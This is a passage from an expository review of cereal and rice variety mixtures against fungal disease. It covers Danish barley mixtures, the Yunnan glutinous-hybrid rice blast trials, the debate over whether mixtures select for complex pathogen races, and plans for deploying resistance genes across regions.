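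These rules prevented overlap within a mixture but not between mixtures. Denmark had 49 approved mixtures for 1997, made from 20 varieties. The variety Lamba was in 71% of them, Goldie in 57% and Meltan in 51%, and three-quarters of the mixtures included a variety with mlo. Danish seed companies each chose for themselves but ended up with much the same overlap as the East German planners.

The official trials of 1983 show what a mixture could do under heavy mildew. Welling, Houmøller and Olsen (1985), in *Sortsblandinger af vårbyg 1983*, sowed four varieties with different resistance at two research stations, with 16 plots of the mixture and four of each variety under each spraying treatment. The results at Roskilde were:

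| | Leaf area with mildew on 6 July, unsprayed | Yield unsprayed (t/ha) | Yield sprayed (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenny | 0% | 5.71 | 6.12 |
| Gunhild | 33.9% | 4.86 | 5.49 |
| Vega | 4.3% | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Harry | 2.2% | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Average of the four | 10.1% | 5.38 | 5.89 |
| Mixture | 1.4% | 5.71 | 6.09 |

The unsprayed mixture yielded 6% more than the average of its components, but no more than Jenny, which had no mildew. At Rønhave, the other station, Jenny again escaped mildew but caught leaf rust and yielded only 4.29 tonnes. The mixture yielded 4.60 tonnes there, more than any of its components. Its advantage was that farmers did not have to guess in spring which disease would matter.

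These mixtures did not fully replace fungicide, but they gained less from it than single varieties did. One spraying at Roskilde raised the mixture's yield by 0.38 tonnes, compared with an average of 0.51 tonnes for single varieties. At Rønhave, where mildew was very heavy, two sprayings raised yields by 0.68 and 0.90 tonnes respectively.

The benefit was smaller over a longer period. The Danish advisory service ran more than 230 barley mixture trials from 1979 to 1991. The unsprayed mixtures yielded between 1% and 7% more than the average of their components, with a mean of 3%. They had less mildew in years when it was severe and about the same amount in years when it was light. Munk reports that the gains shrank further in the mid-1990s, probably because mlo and two other resistances were still fully effective, so there was little disease for the mixtures to prevent.

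Mixtures covered 6–15% of the Danish spring barley area between 1980 and 1997, plus perhaps another 2–3% that farmers mixed from their own seed. In 1996, mixtures covered 62,000 hectares, or 9.7% of the area. Danish farmers grew malting barley only in pure stands, which limited the share of mixtures. The Scottish Crop Research Institute nevertheless lists Denmark among the countries where mixtures were found satisfactory for brewing. Winter barley mixtures, legal from 1987, never exceeded 4% of the winter barley crop.

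### Poland and Switzerland

Poland introduced barley mixtures widely in the 1990s, and they reached 80,000–90,000 hectares. Most were for animal feed. The state variety testing centre grew each candidate mixture beside its component varieties for three years at three or four sites and recommended the best. By the late 1990s, its recommendations included eight spring feed mixtures, two spring malting mixtures and three winter mixtures.

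Mixtures did not always reduce mildew in later Polish trials. *Cultivar mixtures as part of integrated protection of spring barley* (Tratwal and Bocianowski, 2017) reports on every possible pair and trio of five varieties, 20 mixtures in all, grown without fungicide at two sites from 2010 to 2013. Mildew was lower in the mixtures than in the pure stands in 78 of 80 comparisons at Bąków, but in only 60 of 80 at Kościelna Wieś.

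The choice of partners explains some of the failures. Two of the five varieties, Basza and Rubinek, rely on mlo, so combining them adds little diversity in mildew resistance. Mixtures containing both failed to reduce the disease in 11 of 32 comparisons, while the other mixtures failed in 11 of 128. Basza and Rubinek also had little mildew to begin with, so small chance differences between plots could easily hide any benefit.

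Switzerland encouraged mixtures indirectly. From 1992 the government's Extenso scheme paid farmers 800 francs per hectare to grow cereals without fungicides, insecticides or growth regulators. Farmers who joined needed another way to control disease, and barley mixtures became more common. Most mixtures had only two components, and seed suppliers sold them ready-made after research stations or advisers had tested them.

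Swiss wheat was harder to diversify. One variety had covered 60–70% of the area for more than ten years, and few others were in the top quality class that earned the best price, so only one combination was attractive. In 1995 Switzerland began to allow breeders to register lines solely for use in mixtures, but none had submitted such a mixture by the time of Wolfe's collection. Few countries publish how much of their cereal area is under mixtures, so it is hard to say how far the Polish and Swiss practices have lasted.

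### The shift to wheat in Denmark

Since then, the use of mixtures in Denmark has grown mainly in winter wheat, for which selling them was still illegal in 1997. Mixtures made up 1–2% of the wheat area between 2014 and 2019 but about 40% in 2023. More than 90% of Danish wheat goes to animal feed, so few buyers insist on a single variety. Advisers, breeders, seed companies and the environment agency also jointly promoted mixtures, and farmers could compare them with single varieties in the published results of the national trials. SEGES Innovation, the farmers' research and advisory organisation, invited companies to enter winter wheat mixtures in the 2025/26 trials as well.

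The approval criteria in 2023 set a ceiling on disease in the mixture and limited differences in height and ripening. They did not include the old barley rule about separate sources of resistance. A mixture could therefore pass even if its varieties shared a single effective resistance gene, since it would exceed the disease ceiling only after that gene had failed.

Yr15, the yellow rust resistance gene that failed in Britain in 2025, is such a gene. Denmark's national trials compare new wheats with a reference mixture of four widely grown varieties. For 2026 these are Champion, RGT Hexton, NOS Bullseye and Guinness, according to TystofteFonden (2025), which runs official variety testing. Greenhouse tests by Aarhus University (2025) show that the first three have Yr15, and the university expects varieties with that resistance to be generally susceptible in 2026. The mixture is used to compare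 yields and was not designed to control rust, but it reflects what Danish farmers grow. The university also tested a second new race of yellow rust, collected from Guinness.

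## The Yunnan rice mixtures against blast

The best-known trial of variety mixtures took place in Yunnan province, south-west China, in 1998 and 1999. Farmers planted rows of a blast-prone rice variety among rows of a resistant one across whole townships. Unlike the East German barley programme, the trial included pure stands for comparison, which makes the effect of mixing on disease much easier to measure.

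### Glutinous rice beside hybrid rice

Yunnan's wet, cool climate suits rice blast. By the late 1990s farmers there widely grew hybrid rice, which yielded well and had resistance genes that still worked. They also wanted glutinous (sticky) rice, which families serve at festivals and which sold for nearly twice as much. But according to Mew and colleagues, blast destroyed about a third of the glutinous crop, and farmers with susceptible rice sprayed three to eight times a season. The glutinous plants were also tall and weak-stemmed, and tended to lodge (fall over) in wind and rain. Most farmers therefore grew only a small plot of glutinous rice.

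In 1997 Yunnan Agricultural University and the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) began a project to control blast through crop diversity. The researchers first suggested mixing seed, but farmers disliked the idea. The team then tried a chequerboard of fields of about 670 square metres, each planted with a different variety. Blast was still severe in the susceptible fields, probably because most spores landed in the field that produced them.

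Farmers in the village of Zhang Gui Zhai changed the design by planting one row of glutinous rice after every four rows of hybrid, and the glutinous rice had far less blast. A few farmers in the county had been interplanting the two rices since about 1983, but in no fixed pattern. The researchers adopted the row design for their large trial.

### The trials of 1998 and 1999

In 1998 farmers planted mixtures in all the rice fields of five townships in Shiping County, 812 hectares in total. In 1999 the trial grew to 3,342 hectares in ten townships of Shiping and Jianshui counties. Each mixture combined a glutinous variety, Huangkenuo or Zinuo, with a hybrid, Shanyou 63 or Shanyou 22. Farmers kept the usual spacing between hybrid rows and added a row of glutinous rice after every fourth one. In 1999 some chose to add it after every sixth.

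Youyong Zhu of Yunnan Agricultural University and his colleagues picked three fields in each township and divided each field into three plots, one with the mixture, one with only the glutinous variety and one with only the hybrid. They estimated the share of each panicle that blast had killed, and published the results in *Nature* in 2000.

On average, panicle blast on the glutinous rice was 94% less severe in the mixtures than in the pure stands. The results were similar in both years and both counties. The hybrid had little blast to begin with, but mixing reduced it by 1–25% in 1998 and by an average of 59% in 1999. By the second year, farmers in the trial area no longer sprayed their rice against blast.

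The pure stands took up too little of the land to send many spores into the mixtures, as they do in small-plot trials. However, no township grew only pure stands, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of mixing within a field from the benefit of neighbours also growing mixtures.

### What the 89% yield gain means

IRRI's magazine Rice Today reports that mixing raised the yield of glutinous rice by 89%. This figure compares equal areas of glutinous rice in mixtures and in pure stands. It cannot mean that a hectare of mixture produced 89% more glutinous grain than a hectare of pure glutinous rice, because only one row in five of the mixture was glutinous. In a follow-up study, Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2005) likewise give a gain of 80–90% "per unit area".

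Total yield rose much less. The four mixtures yielded 826 to 917 kilograms per hectare more than the hybrid alone. This is a gain of about 10% if the hybrid alone yields 8.6 tonnes per hectare, the average reported by local farmers who did not grow mixtures. The hybrid's yield hardly changed in the mixtures, so nearly all the additional grain was glutinous.

Some reports misstated the yields. The news site Grist wrote that mixed fields yielded 89% more than fields with a single strain. Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Feet of clay* understated the mixture's total yield, putting it at about 90% of that of pure hybrid rice.

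### Why the mixtures worked

Dilution alone could explain a 94% reduction in blast. If one row in five is susceptible and spores land at random, Leonard's formula gives 96% less disease after only two generations of the fungus. But many spores land close to their source, so dilution probably had a smaller effect.

The difference in height also helped. The glutinous plants stood 35 to 40 centimetres taller than the hybrid, so in a mixture their panicles were in the open air above it. In a pure stand they were surrounded by other panicles at the same height. Zhu, Fang and their team measured the moisture around the glutinous rice at eight in the morning, averaging the results over two seasons:

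| | Pure stand | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Days with 100% humidity at panicle height | 20.0 | 2.2 |
| Leaf area covered by dew | 84% | 36% |

Blast spores need a damp surface to germinate, so Zhu and colleagues concluded that drier leaves probably contributed substantially to the control of panicle blast. Their measurements do not show how much of the 94% reduction was due to drier leaves. Testing that would require a mixture of two rice varieties of the same height. Japan's multilines are close to such a mixture, and they controlled panicle blast much less well. The comparison is imperfect, though, because often half the plants in the multilines were susceptible, compared with one row in five in Yunnan.

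Mixing also reduced lodging, because the shorter hybrid held the glutinous plants up. In 2001 neighbouring Sichuan province tested the method on more than 3,000 hectares, in a year when drought kept blast low. Rice Today reported that glutinous rice in pure stands fell over after a rainstorm, while the plants in mixtures stayed upright.

The Sichuan mixtures still yielded 0.5 to 1.0 tonnes per hectare more than the hybrid alone, about the same gain as in Yunnan. With so little blast, disease control cannot explain much of this gain. A simpler explanation is that the mixtures had more plants, since farmers had added glutinous rows without removing any hybrid ones. The trials did not include a hybrid stand with the same number of extra hybrid rows, which would have shown how much of the gain came from denser planting.

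Adding rows should normally reduce the hybrid's yield somewhat, because the plants compete. The loss would be smaller if the two rices used different resources, for example by taking up nutrients at different times. But in a field experiment at Gejiu, also in Yunnan, the two rices hardly complemented each other in this way, and mixing them did little to raise the land's productivity. So it is unclear why the hybrid lost so little yield in the large trial.

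### How far the result applies to other crops

The trial drew wide attention. Farmers Weekly's *Mixed strains can boost yields* (2000) told British farmers that planting different strains of "wheat, rice or other crops" in one field could reduce pesticide use and increase yields. That claim is much broader than the trial, which covered four combinations of rice in one part of one province.

The two kinds of rice were also unusually well suited to each other. One was tall and very susceptible to blast, the other was short and resistant, and different races of blast attacked them. Most wheat or barley varieties are about the same height, so a mixture of them would gain little from drier air. Berkelaar (2004) notes in a summary of the *Nature* paper that even in Yunnan some combinations did not control blast. *Agroecological Rice Production in China* (Luo 2018) includes guidance that the taller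 rice should stand about 30 centimetres above the shorter one, their growing periods should differ by no more than ten days, and their resistance genes should be sufficiently different.

The row design was also a practical choice. Mundt, who took part in the trial, writes that including a random mixture for comparison was impractical. Random mixtures usually control disease better than rows do, but a random mixture of these two varieties would have been much harder to harvest. The glutinous rice ripened about two weeks after the hybrid and sold at a different price, so farmers cut each separately by hand.

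Planting and harvesting the two rices separately took about 17 more days of labour per hectare, at a cost of $39. The farmers in Mew and colleagues' survey had an average of 0.16 hectares of rice, so for them the extra work came to less than three days. A farmer with a combine harvester and a hundred hectares could not handle the two rices separately, and so would have to find a buyer for mixed grain.

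### Why farmers adopted the mixtures

The July 2000 survey covered 104 farmers who had adopted the mixtures and 30 who had not. The adopters sprayed against blast once a season instead of three times and spent about $32 less per hectare on fungicide. After paying for the extra labour, they earned about $320 per hectare more than the others. Most of the extra income came from selling more glutinous rice.

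The survey also reports that adopters harvested 7% more grain per hectare, but this figure is unreliable because it adds the hybrid yield per hectare to the glutinous yield per hectare. Farmers who had not adopted mixtures grew the two rices on separate land, so their sum is not the yield of any real hectare. Adopters had also chosen to change their methods, and they may have differed from their neighbours in other ways. In *Improvement of Technical Efficiency in Rice Farming through Interplanting*, Revilla-Molina, Bastiaans and colleagues studied a larger sample of 200 adopters and 59 other farmers. Adopters got more output from their land, labour and other inputs, though contact with agricultural advisers was also associated with better results.

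The government promoted the method heavily. Officials in Honghe, the prefecture that includes Shiping and Jianshui, ran 286 training courses for more than 25,000 farmers in 2000. Local television showed short films about the mixtures during the commercial breaks of popular programmes. Sources agree that the area grew very quickly, but not on the exact figures:

| Year | Mew and colleagues | Mundt | Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog |
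|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 812 ha | 812 ha | not given |
| 1999 | 3,342 ha | 3,342 ha | 3,300 ha |
| 2000 | 42,500 ha | 25,000 ha | 43,000 ha |
| 2001 | not given | 100,000 ha | 107,000 ha |
| 2002 | not given | not given | more than 200,000 ha |

Rice Today also gives 100,000 hectares for 2001, which would be about an eighth of Yunnan's rice. The 2002 figure has less support because it comes from a blogger's account of a field visit with Zhu. It also matches the target planners had set for 2003.

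The mixtures brought back some traditional rices that farmers had given up because of blast. By 2001 farmers were planting 26 other traditional varieties between rows of hybrid rice in place of the original glutinous ones. *Conserving Traditional Rice Varieties through Management for Crop Diversity* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2003) reports that some of these had previously disappeared from the area. Growing a variety keeps it available to breeders and lets it continue adapting to local conditions, benefits that the yield figures don't measure.

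What happened after 2002 is much less clear. Staff at the university that developed the method wrote in a chapter of Luo's book that it had spread to Yunnan, Sichuan, Hunan and 11 other Chinese provinces and cities, and to farmers in several other Asian countries, but they did not say how large an area it covered. The economists who surveyed the farmers had expected falling prices to limit its spread. Adopters received $487 per tonne for glutinous rice in 1996 but only $346 in 1999, after production had increased. The economists estimated that the gain from mixing would shrink to about $142 per hectare if the price fell to that of hybrid rice. The need for hand labour may also have limited the method's spread as rural workers found better-paid jobs elsewhere.

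### Later trials in Yunnan and Madagascar

Researchers in Yunnan have continued to test the original pair of varieties. *Rice Varieties Intercropping Induced Soil Metabolic and Microbial Recruiting* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 trial of Huangkenuo and Shanyou 63 in Jianshui. Panicle blast was scored on an index from 0 to 100. On Huangkenuo, the index fell from 6.36 in pure stands to 1.97 in the mixture, a reduction of 69%. On the hybrid, Shanyou 63, it fell from 3.08 to 1.96, a difference that could have been due to chance.

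The smaller reduction in Huangkenuo may be partly because the plots measured only 15 square metres, so spores could easily drift between them. There was also much less blast than in a bad year, and the researchers assessed only twelve plants. They suggest that mixing changed the bacteria and chemicals in the soil around the roots in ways that increased resistance. Three of these chemicals reduced blast when the researchers sprayed them on potted rice, but this does not show that the soil contains enough of them to protect plants in the field.

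*Two-component cultivar mixtures reduce rice blast epidemics in an upland agrosystem* (Raboin, Ramanantsoanirina and colleagues, 2012) reports three experiments in Madagascar's highlands that mixed susceptible and resistant varieties of upland rice, which is grown with rain instead of irrigation. Mixing slowed blast in all three, and worked better when one plant in six was susceptible than when half were. Where blast was moderate, the susceptible variety yielded more in mixtures than alone. But in the experiment with the heaviest blast, the susceptible plants ended up as diseased in mixtures as in the pure stand and yielded almost nothing, so a high share of resistant plants did not guarantee results like Yunnan's.

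Rahajaharilaza, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *Upland rice varietal mixtures in Madagascar*, grew four varieties in every possible pair at two sites in 2021–22. The mixtures had less blast than the pure stands and yielded more. The largest yield gain, 60%, was at the site that received less fertiliser. At both sites, yields benefited most when one variety made up three-quarters of the plants, particularly if that variety had been the most productive in earlier tests. These gains come from only one season and from plots of less than five square metres, where edge plants can distort the results. Mixing had no clear effect on bacterial blight or on striga, a parasitic weed.

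Researchers disagree about how much of the yield gain in rice mixtures comes from controlling blast. Song (2024), in *Rice blast control drives yield benefits from variety mixture in rice*, analysed trials from around the world and concluded that disease control is the main cause. But *Crop gains induced by diversification exceed crop losses to diseases and weeds*, a study of ten Madagascan upland varieties grown alone and in pairs, found that the plants' effects on one another mattered more than losses to disease and weeds. Both findings could be right if the main cause depends on the site. Blast was the main limit on glutinous rice yields in Yunnan, while poor soil also limits yields in Madagascar's highlands.

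## Whether mixtures select for pathogens that defeat every component

Most trials of mixtures last only a few seasons, which is long enough to measure disease but not to see how the pathogen evolves. Critics expect mixtures to select for complex races in the longer run, because a race that can infect every component can use the whole field, while other races can use only part of it. If such a race took over, the mixture would be as diseased as a susceptible pure stand, and breeders would have lost several resistance genes at once.

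Mundt argues that a gene should last longer in a mixture than when grown pure over the same total area, because fewer plants expose it to the fungus. The few field observations are consistent with this. Mundt finds it much harder to say whether a set of genes lasts longer in a mixture than in a pyramid or in single varieties released one after another. A proper test would need large areas, many years or both.

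### How large the advantage is

In an equal mixture of n varieties with different resistance genes, a simple race, virulent on one gene, can infect one plant in n. A complex race can infect every plant, so if spores land at random, it produces n times as many new lesions per cycle as the simple race.

The classic reply is that unneeded virulence makes the fungus less fit. Suppose each virulence beyond the first lowers reproduction by a share s. The two races then do equally well when

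(1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/n

If a share a of the spores stays on the plant that produced them, the right-hand side becomes a + (1 − a)/n. The cost needed to hold back the complex race is then much smaller:

| Varieties in the mixture | Cost per extra virulence, all spores scatter | Cost per extra virulence, half stay on the same plant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 37% | 15% |
| 10 | 23% | 6% |

The autoinfection that weakens a mixture's control of disease also weakens selection for complex races. Huang, Kranz and Welz (1994), in *Selection of Pathotypes of Erysiphe-graminis f sp hordei*, found this trade-off in barley mildew. They mixed three varieties and counted how many of the three resistances each mildew sample could overcome. In 1989 the average number rose by 0.049 per mildew generation in a random mixture, 0.031 in alternating rows and 0.025 in strips three rows wide, but did not rise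 significantly in pure stands.

If virulence reduces a pathogen's reproduction, selection could also favour races that defeat some components but not all. With five resistance genes in equal shares, and each additional virulence cutting reproduction by 30%, a race virulent on three of the genes does slightly better than one virulent on two or four. The plant pathologist J. A. Kolmer found a similar pattern when he kept wheat leaf rust on three multilines for 12 generations. Races virulent on three of the five resistance genes took over, while those virulent on four or five stayed rare. But Mundt points out that the same three virulences also increased on the susceptible parent variety, where they were not needed for infection, so these races may have multiplied faster for other reasons.

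### Weak evidence for a cost of virulence

According to Mundt, a thorough review by J. E. Parlevliet found no general link between virulence and poor fitness. Parlevliet suggested that a mutation to virulence often reduces the fungus's fitness at first, but that later mutations elsewhere in its genome make up for the loss. Bacteria can recover in the same way after becoming resistant to an antibiotic. If Parlevliet is right, the reduced fitness would protect a mixture only while the virulence is new, and researchers who test old strains would miss it.

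Some experiments do find that virulence reduces a pathogen's fitness. Burdon, Barrett and colleagues (2014), in *Guiding deployment of resistance in cereals using evolutionary principles*, cite a comparison of crown rust strains on oats in which strains virulent on more resistance genes reproduced less well, but they add that it is hard to tell what such measurements mean for an epidemic. Carson describes another experiment in which some crown rust virulences became rarer over ten generations on a susceptible oat. But the fungus reproduced only asexually in that experiment. Where it can mate, a virulence that starts out in a weak strain can move into a stronger one.

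Newer evidence from rice blast is also ambiguous. Wang, Billings and colleagues (2026), in *Avirulence genes of Magnaporthe oryzae are a pathogen defense arsenal*, examined eight avirulence genes in 840 samples from the southern United States. Four of the genes varied little, and these corresponded to resistance genes that American growers had not used, including Pib and Piz-t from Niigata's multiline. The fungus may have kept these four genes because losing them would harm it, but it also had nothing to gain from losing them, since no rice in the region could detect them.

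### The trial of E77

Carson tested the objection directly on E77, one of the Iowa oat multilines. He grew it beside its ten component lines in St. Paul, Minnesota, from 2004 to 2006 and scored crown rust on the uppermost leaves several times each season. The figures below add up disease severity over the days of each epidemic:

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven more susceptible lines (range) | 340–700 | 344–493 | 244–418 |
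| CI 9176 | 72 | 169 | 97 |
| CI 9285 | 48 | 205 | 51 |
| CI 9287 | 48 | 135 | 69 |
| E77, expected from its lines | 365 | 378 | 304 |
| E77, measured | 252 | 243 | 196 |

E77 had 31%, 36% and 35% less disease than the weighted average of its lines. That is a respectable result for a multiline from the 1970s, since the local rust could by then overcome most of its genes. But in every year the three best lines had less disease when grown alone than the multiline did, although the difference for CI 9176 could be due to chance. Carson thought a reduction of about 30% was probably of limited practical value.

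Carson also collected 1,100 samples of the fungus each year, half early in the epidemic and half late, and tested each on seedlings of all ten lines. In E77, the share of samples that could infect all ten lines rose during every season, though not significantly in 2005, and had reached 30% by late 2006. He multiplied this share by the amount of disease to estimate how abundant these strains were. They ended each season more abundant in E77 than in the average pure stand, even though E77 had less disease overall.

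However, strains that could infect all ten lines also became more common in pure stands of CI 9285 in all three years, so mixing was not the only cause. Few strains could infect this line, and the ones that did probably tended to have the other virulences too. A farmer who grew the most resistant lines alone would therefore also have selected for super-races.

The site made this a severe test. Its oat plots lie between parallel hedges of buckthorn. Each spring, researchers lay infected straw from the previous season on the hedges, where the crown rust fungus mates before spreading to the oats, so strains with many virulences are present from the start. The heavy supply of outside spores and the small plots also weaken dilution. Carson suggests the nursery may be a worst case, though oat fields next to wild buckthorn may come close to it.

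The trial could not show whether super-races build up from year to year. The straw was a random sample from the whole nursery, so each epidemic started from a fresh mix of strains rather than the survivors on E77. Commercial experience does not settle the question either. Iowa's multilines once covered up to 400,000 hectares, but growers soon abandoned them, mainly because newer varieties performed better.

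### A larger share of a smaller population

K. M. Chin and Martin Wolfe had reached a more favourable result with barley mildew in 1984. Complex races made up a larger share of the mildew in their mixture of three varieties than in pure stands. But Chin and Wolfe also counted mildew colonies per tiller, and found that the most complex race was less abundant in the mixture. Invented numbers show how both can be true:

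| Colonies per 100 tillers | Pure stands | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Simple races | 900 | 220 |
| Complex race | 100 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 |
| Complex race's share | 10% | 27% |

The complex race's share nearly triples, mostly because the mixture removes so many of its competitors. The fall from 100 colonies to 80 may matter more for the farmer and the next season's epidemic.

Dilution cannot explain that fall, because a complex race can infect every plant it reaches. In greenhouse tests, Chin and Wolfe used mildew that could overcome the resistance genes of two varieties, Hassan and Wing. Mildew from pure stands of Hassan infected Hassan more efficiently than Wing, and mildew from pure stands of Wing did the reverse. Mildew from a mixture of the two infected both less efficiently. These results suggest that the fall occurs because a strain that keeps moving between varieties cannot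 adapt fully to either one's other genes.

This may also be why Carson's result was different. E77's lines are near-isogenic, so a rust strain well adapted to one should be well adapted to all. If so, mixtures of ordinary varieties should limit super-races better than multilines, though nobody has compared the two directly. In one wheat experiment, variety mixtures also reduced the absolute number of complex yellow rust races, but Mundt notes that the experiment included only one susceptible pure stand.

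A multiline can remain useful even after a super-race emerges. Mundt cites an experiment in which researchers infected an oat multiline with a crown rust race virulent on all six of its resistance genes, and the multiline still reduced disease as well as before.

### East Germany and Czechoslovakia

Barley mildew became more complex in East Germany as mixtures spread there. It followed the same trend in Czechoslovakia, where farmers did not grow mixtures. Mundt reports the suggestion that spores from elsewhere caused the East German increase, rather than selection by the mixtures.

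Spores cross the border in both directions, which weakens the comparison. East German mixtures could have selected complex races that blew into Czechoslovakia. The amount of mildew provides better evidence. After several years of growing mixtures, races that combined virulence on two of the three most widely used resistances made up a larger share of East German mildew but were no more numerous.

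Races can also become more complex when breeders release one resistance gene after another in pure stands, as happened with crown rust of oats. *Pathogen Populations Evolve to Greater Race Complexity in Agricultural Systems* (2012) reports that race complexity also rose in barley scald. In wheat mildew from the north-western Himalayas, the average number of virulences per strain rose between the late 1990s and the late 2010s, according to *Deciphering a pathogen's evolution* (2026). A rise in complexity under mixtures therefore counts against them only if it is faster than the rise without them.

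### Winter, weather and immigrants

Chance can also slow the evolution of a super-race. Most of a fungal population dies between crops, and a new race that combines many virulences with good fitness will be rare at first, so it can easily die out over winter. Most of the models that Mundt reviewed in 2002 concluded that complex races would eventually dominate, though perhaps slowly enough for growers to manage. The models left out these chance losses, so they may have overstated the danger.

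The weather can favour different races from year to year. Researchers followed yellow rust in five wheat mixtures at two sites for two years. Races that could infect two of the three varieties often dominated at one site or in one year, but none did so at both sites in both years.

Selection for complex pathogens, which can attack two or more components of a mixture, is slower if most of the spores that start an epidemic come from districts without mixtures. This protection shrinks as more farmers adopt similar mixtures, because more of the arriving spores then come from mixtures too. Arriving spores can also be complex already. *Recent developments in using variety mixtures to control powdery mildew of barley* (Wolfe, 1991) reports a long-term experiment in which mixtures of three barley varieties kept their yield advantage even as more of the arriving mildew was complex.

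### Recent trials and models

In *Annual dynamics of Zymoseptoria tritici populations in wheat cultivar mixtures*, Orellana-Torrejon, Vidal and colleagues (2022) measured both the share and the abundance of virulent strains of the fungus that causes Septoria tritici blotch. They mixed the wheat variety Apache with Cellule, which has the resistance gene Stb16q. About 13–14% of local strains were virulent on that gene and could infect both varieties. In 2019, virulent strains occupied about a fifth as much leaf area in the mixtures as in pure Cellule, but in 2018 the difference was not significant. Virulent strains were no less aggressive than others on Apache, so there was no sign that virulence put them at a disadvantage there.

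Replacing pure Cellule with a mixture slows the spread of virulence, but replacing pure Apache with a mixture speeds it up. Virulent strains made up a smaller share of the population in the mixtures than in pure Cellule, where only they can multiply. On the Apache plants, their share rose with the proportion of Cellule in the mixture.

In a follow-up study, *The impact of wheat cultivar mixtures on virulence dynamics in Zymoseptoria tritici* (2022), Orellana-Torrejon, Vidal and colleagues tested 1,440 strains that had formed by mating on the straw after harvest. Virulence was still less common in the mixtures than in pure Cellule going into the next season. Mating even increased the share of avirulent strains on Cellule straw. According to *How large and diverse are field populations of fungal plant pathogens?* (2022), avirulent strains that land on Cellule can mate with virulent ones there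 without infecting the plant.

Unequal proportions might keep a super-race out altogether. Clin, Grognard and colleagues (2023), in *The proportion of resistant hosts in mixtures should be biased*, modelled two resistant varieties and found that a ratio such as 80:20 can work better than 50:50. The smaller share should go to the variety whose resistance is costlier for the pathogen to overcome. Without induced resistance, and if the pathogen of the main variety is already established, their equations imply that the super-race cannot invade when

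p < c ÷ R

where p is the share of the minor variety, c is the cost of overcoming its resistance, and R is the number of plants that one plant infected with the super-race would infect in a healthy field. If R is 1.5 and the cost is 30%, the minor variety must stay below 20% of the plants. If the cost is 5%, the limit falls to about 3%, and if virulence costs nothing the super-race can always invade. The advice is therefore only as good as the evidence for costs.

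### Changing the components

Growers can respond to a super-race by changing the mixture. If a race can infect all four varieties in an equal mixture, replacing one of them with a variety it cannot infect removes a quarter of its host plants. Mundt recommends against growing any single mixture everywhere or every year, and notes that growers often vary their mixtures without planning to. Some wheat growers in Oregon blend each new variety into the mixture they already have. In Washington, farmers sowed at least 16 wheat mixtures in autumn 2000.

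Niigata's experience suggests that changing the resistant lines in a mixture can work, since the race that could infect its whole 2010 rice blend disappeared after the prefecture did so. But growers need a replacement gene that the race cannot overcome. If virulence declines once its matching gene is out of use, as it did in Niigata, growers can rotate a few genes. Crown rust of oats keeps its old virulences, so each change would need a new gene, and mixing would only make breeders use up resistance genes more slowly.

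Growers cannot replace the plants in an orchard or plantation every few years, although they can choose a different mixture for each new planting. They may not need to change the mixture more often than that. *Super-races are not likely to dominate a fungal population* (2012), a simulation study, concludes that a super-race is unlikely to take over within the life of a perennial plantation.

Carson preferred partial resistance for oats, but in 2009 most American oat breeding programmes did not use it, partly because many plants that had it ripened late or performed poorly in other ways.

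## Spreading resistance genes across regions, fields and years

When farmers change the components of a mixture, they decide which resistance genes to grow in one field. Breeders and advisers can also plan where and in which years farmers grow each gene across a district or a continent, which plant pathologists call gene deployment. The most ambitious plan would have divided the oat regions of central North America into zones, each with its own genes against crown rust.

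### The 1969 plan for oat crown rust

J. Artie Browning and Kenneth Frey, who bred Iowa's multilines, drew up the plan with Marr Simons and H. C. Murphy of the US Department of Agriculture. It appeared in Iowa State University's *Disease Consequences of Intensive and Extensive Culture of Field Crops* (1969). They based the plan on the rust's yearly migration. The fungus seldom survives the winter north of central Texas, or the hot months between harvest and autumn sowing in Texas and northern Mexico. Winds carry its spores north in spring, as far as the Canadian prairies, and south again in autumn. The route is about 4,000 kilometres long, and each end depends on the other for new infections.

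Breeders had made it easy for rust to spread by using the same resistance genes along the whole route. Oats descended from one resistant parent, Victoria, covered about 92% of Iowa's oat area in 1945. By 1949, descendants of another, Bond, covered 98%. Stem rust race 7, which could infect the Bond oats, then rose to more than 80% of American samples in 1953.

In a two-gene version of the plan, southern breeders would use only resistance gene R1 and northern breeders only R2. Race 1, which is virulent on R1, could multiply in Texas over the winter, but its spores would land on R2 oats when they blew north in spring. Race 2, which is virulent on R2, could infect the northern crop in summer, but its spores would land on R1 oats when they blew south in autumn. Only a race virulent on both genes could complete the yearly circuit.

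The four scientists thought the fungus might still spread from one zone to another if each zone had only three or four genes. They proposed eight to ten genes per zone, preferably in multilines. The southern zone would end where crown rust stops overwintering, probably in central Texas. The Canadian prairies and neighbouring states could form a third zone. Iowa had at least 19 genes not yet used in commercial cultivars, enough for only two zones.

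Multilines would have weakened the barrier in one respect, because each plant has only one of the genes and a race virulent on one southern gene and one northern gene could survive all year. But that race could infect only about one plant in ten in either region, so it would spread slowly.

Edgar McFadden, the breeder of Hope wheat, had suggested similar zones for oat stem rust in 1943. Some colleagues objected that spores would blow over one zone into the next, but most hoped to combine resistance to all races in one plant.

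By 1969 there was also some evidence from unplanned tests. In the late 1940s a new blight forced American breeders to replace Victoria oats with Bond oats, while Canadian breeders kept the older type, which had a different stem rust gene. Race 7 of stem rust multiplied on the American crop and blew into Canada, but could not infect the oats there. The races that could infect Canadian oats did not increase in the central United States, because the Bond oats resisted them. In Indiana, Vigo wheat had a leaf rust resistance that wheats to the south lacked, and it escaped damage even in severe years. These cases support growing different resistance genes in different regions, although Vigo's resistance may have lasted partly because few other wheats had it.

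Oat breeders seem never to have carried out the plan. Countries had to agree on it before any of the genes entered a commercial cultivar, because the genes would be hard to withdraw afterwards. Carson's later history of crown rust describes the piecemeal use that the four scientists had warned against. The plan also assumed that buckthorn no longer mattered. Where the shrub still grows near oat fields, the fungus can survive the northern winter and does not have to pass through the southern zone.

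### Four ways to use two genes

Zones are one version of a mosaic, in which different fields have different resistance genes. Farmers can also mix the genes within a field, grow them in different years or combine them in every plant. Suppose a district has 100 wheat fields and breeders have two genes, R1 and R2:

| Strategy | What farmers sow | Plants that race 1 can infect |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | R1 in 50 fields, R2 in the other 50 | every plant in 50 fields |
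| Mixture | R1 and R2 plants together in all 100 fields | half the plants in every field |
| Rotation | R1 in all 100 fields one year, R2 the next | every plant one year, none the next |
| Pyramid | plants with both genes in all 100 fields | none |

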